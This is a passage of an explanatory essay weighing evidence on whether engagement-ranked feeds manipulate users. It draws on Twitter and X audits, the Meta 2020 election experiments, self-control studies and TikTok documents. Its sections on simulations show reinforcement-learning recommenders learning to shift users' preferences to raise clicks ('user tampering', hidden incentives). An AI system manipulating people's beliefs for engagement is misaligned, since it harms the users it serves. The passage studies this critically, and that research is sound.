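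Clegg accepts much of this. He wrote that people should be able to adjust their feeds "in the cold light of day", and that Facebook surveyed users to see past the immediate pull of sensational posts. He also acknowledged that the company's own decision-makers set the parameters. If so, the feed never reflects users' choices alone, because someone at the company has decided how many likes a comment is worth. But he has not given up the broader case. In September 2025, after leaving Meta, he argued at an event that charges of manipulation against social media are overblown, according to Intelligence Squared's *Nick Clegg on Meta, AI and the Battle for Big Tech*.

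### Why influence may be weak

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers psychological support for the second case, that feeds do not change people much. He argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain. On his account, most propaganda and campaigning either fails or reaches people who already agreed with it.

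This kind of vigilance protects people best against false claims, but a feed mostly selects other people's claims. Someone who checks every burglary report and finds it true can still overestimate how common burglary is if their feed shows them every break-in within fifty miles. People also find it hard to allow for what a platform stands to gain when it hides its objective.

In their review, Budak and colleagues argue that people who see a lot of false or extreme material have mostly gone looking for it. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, and only 0.4% of the site's recommendations led to such a channel. These viewers tended to have already expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, people moved to similar sites and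 overall consumption of fringe material did not noticeably fall. David Rothschild, a co-author of the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

One of the studies they cite comes closer than the others to separating the algorithm's effect from the audience's choices. Researchers trained bots on real people's YouTube histories and had them follow the site's recommendations. The bots ended up with less partisan videos than the people had watched, which suggests that viewers' own choices drew them towards partisan material more than the recommendations did. But earlier recommendations had helped shape those histories, and Budak and colleagues admit that this feedback makes the effect of viewers' own preferences hard to isolate. In another study, 41% of views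 of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube, but 36% came straight after another YouTube video, so the site was still a significant route to extreme material.

The review also gives reasons to distrust earlier alarms. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook. Newspapers repeated that figure widely, but far fewer people heard that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the News Feed. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and researchers found no association between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Journalists called France's yellow vest movement a creation of Facebook, although the French were holding street protests long before social media existed. Yet past false alarms are only weak evidence that the next alarm will be false, and people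 have also been slow to accept real harms, such as those of tobacco.

A small percentage of views can also be a large number. According to the review, the twenty most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776.3 million views, or 0.04% of the total. That implies nearly two trillion views in three months, so even one view in ten thousand would be almost 200 million. Budak and colleagues accept this, and want researchers and platforms to concentrate on the small groups who see the most extreme material. For these groups, they find the evidence linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest worrying. They also expect the problem to be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms moderate less and researchers have little data. Other scholars think even this is too relaxed. In a separate Nature commentary covered by Scientific American, they argued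 that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people suppose.

The review covers only false and inflammatory content, not effects on mental health, so it does little to answer Lessig's example of doomscrolling. The gap matters because users can demand content that harms them. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into a stream of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). The Commission objected that the more someone interacts with such videos, the more of them the feed supplies. A log would record those interactions as demand. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them.

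Some of the same sceptics have extended the case to AI. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They thought that making false content easier to produce changes little if demand limits its spread. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* similarly objects to a 2024 World Economic Forum report that ranked AI-powered misinformation above war as a threat over the following two years. These arguments concern the supply of content, so they apply less well to a chatbot that answers one person's objections. Simon, Altay and Mercier also wrote before most of the large experiments on such chatbots.

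### How the two cases fit together

The argument that users choose their feeds is an objection to the third of Lessig's eight steps, that what raises engagement often differs from what people want for themselves. If the objection succeeds, the platform's end and the user's do not conflict, so the fifth step no longer applies to feeds. The argument that influence is weak is an objection to the fourth step, that the software can exploit people's weaknesses well enough to change what they do. It also counts against the seventh step if the same limits hold for AI built to persuade. Neither argument gives a reason to doubt that feeds rank for engagement or that companies chose to do so.

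Either case could be right and the other wrong.

| | Feeds change people a lot | Feeds change people little |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement tracks what people want | A feed can alter someone's life in a way they welcome | A feed is a convenience, like a well-stocked shop |
| Engagement departs from what people want | Lessig's argument holds for feeds | A feed wastes people's time but leaves their beliefs and tastes alone |

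Megan and Jake belong in the top left. According to Every, neither would have changed their faith without YouTube, and both are glad they changed it. The bottom right is for someone who scrolls an hour longer than she meant to but keeps the same opinions and tastes.

The evidence for the two cases is more closely linked than the table suggests. If feeds can reshape people's tastes, continued use is a poor sign that a feed serves them, because people who have learned to like what it supplies will keep using it just as people who liked it from the start would. Even Megan, who is content, is judging as the person she became after all those sermons. So the argument that users choose their feeds depends on feeds having only a modest effect on what users want.

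### The disputed questions

The disagreement comes down to six questions. Evidence can settle most of them, at least in principle.

1. Do feeds give people what they say they want? Experiments can compare an engagement ranking with one built on users' own answers. Studies of self-control, and of platforms that people use only because everyone else does, also bear on this.
2. Do feeds change people's beliefs, moods and tastes, or only serve the ones they already had? The most direct test is to alter people's feeds at random and see what happens to them.
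3. When does influence count as manipulation? This is partly a question about concepts. Two people could agree on every effect of a feed and still disagree about whether it wronged anyone.
4. How persuasive are conversational models, meaning large language models that people use through dialogue? If they change minds much more effectively than posts and advertisements do, weak effects from feeds would offer little reassurance.
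5. Do companies train chatbots to raise engagement, or does charging for subscriptions give them a different objective?
6. How far does evidence from feeds apply to more capable models? Most of it concerns software that chooses among things other people made, on platforms that have since changed.

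## Do feeds give people what they say they want?

Lessig's argument holds only if what engages users differs fairly often from what they want. A mathematical model shows how this could happen even on a well-meaning platform, and several experiments give some idea of how much it does.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

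Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self looks ahead and compares a visit with other uses of the time. The impulsive self reacts faster, so the reflective self can leave only after an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive one.

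A simplified case shows how a platform could go wrong. Suppose the platform can fill a person's feed with either junk or good content, and each item takes time that the person values at 0.5. After each junk item, the person scrolls on with probability 0.9, so they see 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 junk items on average.

| | Chance of scrolling on | Average items seen | Value per item | Net value of the visit |
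|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −3 |
| Good content | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = +1 |

A platform that measures only how much people view will show them junk. Its staff may want to make people happy, but they are using the length of a visit as a proxy for enjoyment.

A person who knew that a visit would leave them 3 worse off would not open the app, so this case requires someone who doesn't foresee the loss. In the full model, the reflective self does foresee it, and the result depends on four quantities: the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested (v), what the time would be worth elsewhere (W), the chance after each item that the reflective self wants more (q), and the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to see another (p), which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

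value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each line, the part with q covers the items the reflective self wants, and the part with p covers the items the person sees after that, which take up time and provide no value.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a person sees two items and gains 4 if nothing is moreish (p = 0). If p rises to 0.5, they see three items and gain 3. At 0.8 they see six items and gain nothing. Above 0.8 a visit would make them worse off, so they stop coming. A platform that could change only p and wanted only to lengthen visits would therefore choose 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves users exactly as well off as if they had never visited.

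Content often varies in value as well as moreishness, and better content also makes people stay longer. Engagement is a good proxy if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Otherwise, the platform can't tell from its logs whether a longer visit means the content has become better or just harder to put down. Surveys can help. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower people's ratings, the platform should rely less on engagement. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the general mistake as predicting clicks while hoping to identify preferences.

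The model supports Lessig's claim that engagement can differ from what people want, but it makes the company's motives less important. A charity that ranked posts by the same data would make the same error, and so would a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf. In Lessig's terms, an objective can fail users even when the people who set it aren't hostile to them. The profit motive matters more to whether the error is found, because a company that earns money from long visits has less reason to look for it.

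Users might also try to correct the feed themselves by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to cover this. Refusing an item means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. The rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Clegg's picture of the user and the algorithm making dinner together therefore fits patient users best. But Shirali also finds that people need to look much less far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. The "not interested" buttons on YouTube and X are roughly this kind of signal.

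### What Twitter users wanted to see

The closest test of a real ranking system is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and rated each tweet on whether they wanted to see others like it and how it made them feel.

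The table gives the difference between the two lists in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see more tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
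| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest-first ones, and reading them made people a little happier as well as angrier. Newest-first is a low standard, because it orders tweets without regard to what anyone wants, and for political tweets Twitter's ranking did worse than that. The company's own experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed, but the extra time seems to have brought them very little extra satisfaction.

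Because both lists came from the same people's accounts, the audit can separate the effect of the ranking from most of the effect of whom they chose to follow. But people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so it probably had some influence on the newest-first list too. The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

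Twitter has since become X and replaced its ranking code. In April 2023 the system predicted ten kinds of engagement, far fewer than X predicts now. X's heavy penalty for "not interested" could narrow the gap for people who use the button. But X still ranks posts by adding up predicted actions, so the likely cause of the gap remains. The sizes in the table describe Twitter in early 2023 and may be quite wrong for X today.

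Milli and colleagues also tried an alternative. From each person's twenty or so tweets, they picked the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. This list was bound to do better on stated preferences, but it was also less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking.

However, the feed based on what people said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. This counts in the platforms' favour, since giving people what they ask for could reinforce the views they already hold. The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had selected, because it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility,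 the list became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

### News preferences in 2026

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found no such narrowing. Young Americans had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more.

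The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none. This is a lenient test, because splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each only 1.25. The researchers wanted to interview people with a gap and excluded everyone else, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

The 20 people interviewed each built a news feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds drew on more trustworthy sources than a ranking by total engagement did, and were about as politically mixed. People may well be more broad-minded when choosing for an imaginary user than for themselves, which could explain the difference from the Twitter audit. The researchers had also stocked the collection with posts from both sides.

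Records of ordinary use give a more mixed picture. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses logs from January to June 2026 from a mobile news app that asks people to choose their interests. For 77% of the 698 users whom Park could compare, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but shuffling the stated interests among users still produced a match for 62%. Agreement was much lower when each user's stated interests were compared with their three most-clicked categories. On average, only 23% of the categories in either list appeared in both.

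People also clicked on a narrower range of news than the app recommended. The most popular category took 69% of clicks, while the most recommended one made up 37% of recommendations. Much of this difference arises because people click on far fewer articles than the app suggests, but among users with enough data, clicks remained more concentrated even after Park corrected for that. This partly supports the platforms' claim that users themselves narrow what they read. But the app could still be partly responsible, because nearly two-thirds of clicks came through its headline sections, and where headlines are placed also affects what people read. A click on this app shows only that someone opened an article, so some of the mismatch may be between what people like to read and what they only glance at.

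### Time people wish they had not spent

A person can approve of every post in a feed and still regret how long they spent on it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they actually spend. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did something similar in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and offered a randomly chosen group an app for setting daily limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override it.

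Without being paid to, 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the last weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, the group with access to limits spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on these apps. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they trusted their future selves to stop.

A second random group received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and between three and six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. They combine both results in an economic model and estimate that people would use social media 31% less if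 they had no self-control problems. The estimate is larger than the measured effect of the limits because habit compounds the problem, and it depends on assumptions about how habits fade.

People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The researchers estimate that overuse in the United States costs roughly $20 billion a year, well below estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion for a single platform's value to its users. Many people therefore spend longer on social media than they would choose in advance and still gain from it overall.

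This fits the full version of the two-selves model better than the simplified one. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so most could roughly predict how much time they would spend. People who can do this should tend to avoid apps that would leave them worse off, but they may keep using apps that benefit them even if they lose some of the benefit by scrolling too much.

The experiment did not change how anyone's feed was ranked, and it included web browsers, so some of the 31% would presumably remain with a different feed. Participants also had help setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But short videos have become much more popular since 2020, and may be harder to stop watching.

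### Platforms that users would rather not have

People might use a platform they would rather be without because others use it, not only because they lack self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and summarised the results from more than 1,000 American college students in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average when everyone else kept theirs, but the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus, including themselves. The results for Instagram were similar.

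Both answers are consistent if a student who quits alone misses jokes, plans and gossip that everyone else has seen. Students most often mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they used a platform they would rather nobody had. Some also mentioned entertainment or information, so the product has some value to them.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that the benefits of TikTok and Instagram looked positive on the usual measure, how much money users want for giving them up, but turned negative once they counted the harm to people who stay away. This supports the suspicion that the large sums people want for giving up Facebook partly reflect what they would lose by leaving while their friends stay. A company can gain users by making it more unpleasant to be absent, and this would look like success in its engagement figures.

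However, college students depend unusually heavily on one another's company, and a month without TikTok on one campus is a smaller change than a world without it. A TikTok that showed the newest videos first might trap them just as well. The result undermines the inference that people want what they use, but it doesn't show that the ranking is at fault.

### What companies' own documents show

According to documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook, staff proposed in 2020 to stop boosting heavily reshared posts. Zuckerberg's condition was that the change must not reduce the interactions measure by much, so staff could pursue other goals as long as they kept that number up.

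The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, publicised more internal papers from Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok that came out in the 2026 social media addiction trials. In a complaint against TikTok, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) quotes the company as writing that its advertising model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app". The complaint also alleges that TikTok strictly limits any change, including a safety change, that could reduce that time. The alleged rule is much the same as Zuckerberg's condition. In a staff video reported by RNZ (2025), a TikTok employee said the company's goals were "not necessarily congruent with good mental health".

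State investigators sometimes read more into company documents than they contain. According to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), TikTok calculated that people form a habit after 260 videos. Investigators in Kentucky concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. Allcott and colleagues define a habit as an addiction only when people also have trouble controlling it, which a count of videos doesn't measure. The TikTok documents also describe the company adjusting its feed to show more people it considered attractive, which shows that staff build their own tastes into a ranking too.

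In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok review that shows how the company weighed a safeguard against engagement. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop showing people long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. It withheld the change from about 10% of its American users, or about 15 million people, partly to measure the effect on the number of daily users, according to Android Authority. The review described this as a trade-off between users' safety and measuring the damage to core metrics, and recommended cutting the group to below 1%, according to Shopifreaks' digest of the Bloomberg story, *TikTok kept 10% of US users out* (2026).

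The group included minors, and the review examined the account of one, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In a letter to TikTok, two US senators cite the review's finding that 73% of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or personal struggles (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). We cannot tell from one case what the safeguard would have changed for him.

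About 90% of users received the safeguard, so this isn't quite a case of a company rejecting a proposal to protect engagement. The senators accept that testing is common practice, and a company needs some comparison group to learn whether a safeguard works. The size of this group is harder to justify, because 1% of TikTok's American users would still have been about 1.5 million people, which is enough for most tests. The senators asked whether TikTok had ever dropped a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and the reported review does not settle that.

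Leakers and lawyers choose the most damaging documents, so these are a poor guide to how often companies put engagement ahead of users' interests. They are better evidence of how companies judge a change. In both the Facebook and TikTok cases, staff knew of a possible improvement for users, and the company wanted to know how much it would reduce engagement.

### Whether stated preferences deserve authority

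When people say they want one thing and do another, someone still has to decide which counts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self should take priority. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers a reason for this. He distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. On his view, people who act on desires they reject are estranged from themselves, like addicts who hate their addiction.

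In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies this to feeds, using an example from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar of a person who clicks on headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now but would prefer not to be so easily tempted. A feed that learns from those clicks will supply more of the headlines. Brown adds that someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, consider them a waste of time, be watching out of dislike, or have looked up to talk to their spouse. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued in the 1970s that observers cannot work out people's preferences just by watching what they choose.

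Brown concludes that recommender systems can't track second-order preferences, because they rely mainly on behaviour that doesn't reveal them. This is too sweeping. Twelve seconds of viewing doesn't reveal a second-order preference, but giving up $4.20 to restrict one's own phone is a very clear sign of one. Platforms could learn a lot from deliberate actions, such as unfollowing an account or setting a limit. Some stated preferences are also not second-order. When Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted more tweets like the one in front of them, people could answer without considering what sort of person they wished to be.

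Survey answers can also mislead. People may say they want foreign news because they think they ought to, which is one reason Kim and colleagues had participants design feeds for someone else. Brown notes that people form some preferences only when asked about them, so the wording of a question may help create the answer. What people want on reflection is also not always good for others. Someone who calmly prefers never to hear from political opponents has a strong claim to decide what they read, but a democracy may suffer if many people make the same choice.

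These doubts make it unwise to replace engagement with survey answers entirely. They are a weaker reason to trust engagement when the two conflict over something private, like bedtime. If someone has thought about when they want to stop scrolling and has tried to stick to it, it is hard to see why a few more minutes of scrolling is better evidence of what they want.

Another limitation of stated preferences is that people may not yet know what they want. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and a playlist described as "sapphic". A system that relied only on her stated interests might never have made these recommendations. But users cannot see why an item appears, so they can also draw the wrong conclusion from it. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts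 aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives, but the system may have picked the posts because of the part of London she lives in.

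## Do feeds change people or only serve them?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that feeds change people's beliefs and tastes. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), he says that a system rewarded for each click gets more clicks by changing people than by showing them things they already like. The best way, he says, is to send them "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone who will click more readily on whatever comes next.

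In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told senators that theory and simulations "suggest" recommender systems learn to change users' behaviour over a long period so that their choices become more predictable. He added that people with extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, so one would expect polarisation to grow even though the algorithms have no politics. In the interview, he cited mathematical models for the claim about behaviour.

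Predictability helps a system that maximises clicks only by making it easier to choose posts a person will click. The system gains nothing from someone who is perfectly predictable because they never click.

Russell claims that feeds change people and that they do so because their training rewards it. Evidence can separate the two claims, because a feed could shift people's opinions as a side effect that did nothing for engagement. Lessig's argument depends only on the first claim, but the second would make matters worse, because a more capable system would then get better at changing people.

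### When training rewards changing people

Whether a system gains from changing people depends on how far ahead its training counts rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone clicks on 50% of calm posts and 30% of partisan ones, but seeing one partisan post raises their rate for later partisan posts to 60%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click will always show calm posts, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A system that maximises clicks over ten posts will show partisan ones, because they get 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7 clicks, while calm posts get 10 × 0.5 = 5.

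Engineers call a system myopic if it considers only the immediate reward. Reinforcement learning can look further ahead. It usually does so by maximising a discounted sum:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. In the example, if the posts continue indefinitely, changing the person gives a higher discounted total reward once γ exceeds two-thirds.

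X's published formula is closer to the myopic kind, since it scores each post by how the viewer is likely to react to that post. But platforms are increasingly interested in optimising for long-term engagement, and researchers at YouTube and Meta have published work on using reinforcement learning to do it.

A system that could get more clicks by changing people may still fail to learn how. Learning is easy in the example because a single post doubles the click rate. If the same change took fifty partisan posts, the system would lose ten clicks and need another hundred posts to recover them. It would also have to detect this slow effect among the other things that make people click more or less from week to week. Matching people's present tastes is much easier to learn and brings clicks immediately.

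Keeping a system myopic is harder than it sounds, however. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will face later. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A myopic learner should defect every time, and ordinary ones almost always learned to.

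The researchers then added population-based training, an outer process that runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Learners that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so they were scoring well when the outer process compared them, and it copied them.

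Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a toy news recommender, where users became more interested in the topic of the article at the top and came back less if they disliked what they saw. With the outer process, the system's predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

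A company's product tests are a little like this outer process. If engineers try several versions of a myopic ranking for a month and keep the one that brings people back most often, they may unintentionally select a version that changes people. But a company compares far fewer versions than an automated process does, so the selection is probably much weaker.

### What the simulations leave open

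*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for the behaviour Russell describes. The test compares what a system learned to recommend with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system exploits "user tampering". The definition does not require harm, so it would also cover a music service that learned to introduce listeners to jazz because they would come to love it.

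In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes thirty recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever the system shows a post from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which people became more polarised after seeing a lot of content from political opponents, but simplified it heavily.

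The system used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, before switching in the second half to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did neither with centrists, because its recommendations could not change them.

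This strategy won hardly more clicks than a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then favoured whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one did about as well. It also suggests that a platform might be able to rule out tampering without losing many clicks.

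Russell co-wrote the simulation study he cited to the Senate, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It represents a person's preferences as a direction on a circle, and an item is worth more to the person the closer its direction is to theirs. The simulated users drift towards preferences that their feed will satisfy more easily, an assumption based on a model from economics. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from users it moves there.

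The researchers scored each system's recommendations by the preferences users had at the time, and again by the preferences they had started with.

| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences | Value by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system looks best by the measure a platform would use. Its recommendations suited users' changed preferences, but had slightly negative value by their original ones. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, though less far. The penalised version was also rewarded for items that users would have valued under their original preferences, or under those they would have developed on a random feed. It lost about 30% of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues do not think a feed should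 keep people as they are, since preferences also change for good reasons. They treat the comparisons with original and random-feed preferences as rough warnings that a change deserves a closer look.

They also acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice. In all three simulations, the researchers decided in advance how people respond to what they see. The results show that a long-horizon system can learn to change people who are easy to change in a profitable direction, but not that real people are like this, or that any platform trains its system over a long enough period to learn whether they are.

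### Experiments on real feeds

*Science* published a large-scale experiment on such questions two days after Russell told the senators that secrecy at social media companies made such experiments impossible. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the study, which was run with Meta during the 2020 US election and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a newest-first feed instead of the ranked one.

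These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. Their political knowledge, their positions on issues and their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, calls the experiment a landmark study. In a companion experiment on Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

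An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants and was independent of the company, according to Nature Asia (2026). The researchers surveyed participants before and after the experiment and used a browser extension to record the contents of their feeds.

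*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found that moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased people's engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

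Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, which led people to follow conservative activists. After the switch, they still followed those accounts and kept seeing their posts.

This may help explain the earlier results from Meta. Most people in the 2020 study had presumably used ranked feeds for years, so switching the ranking off could test only whether its effects would wear off within three months. But Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also differed in their users, content and ranking. The people who moved to X's ranked feed had been using the chronological one, so they may not respond as typical users would.

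The experiment is good evidence that a real feed changed some political opinions, but it offers little support for Russell's account of why. Party allegiance did not strengthen, and nothing in the result suggests that X's system favoured conservative posts because people converted by them would click more. A simpler explanation is that the ranking favoured certain posts, perhaps because they drew reactions that year or because of choices at the company, and readers absorbed some of what they saw. X's ranking code has since changed, so the effect could now run in a different direction.

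Turning a ranking off changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one thing. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension re-ordered the X feeds of 1,256 people. It used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic acts. Some participants saw fewer of these posts than usual, and others saw more.

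Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became more than two points warmer, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties in the United States. The change in each person was small, but it took only ten days. When Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's own ranking, it was already showing people more hostile posts.

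The YouTube evidence is less alarming. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their policy opinions. The researchers conclude that the burden of proof now falls on those who say that algorithms polarise people.

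That conclusion is fair for short sessions and opinions on familiar policies. Many Americans have heard the arguments about gun control for decades, so a few more videos are unlikely to sway them. Feelings about opponents, or opinions about a criminal case still in the news, may be easier to move. This would fit the results from X, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of opinion on the same feed.

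### A campaign that retrained the recommender

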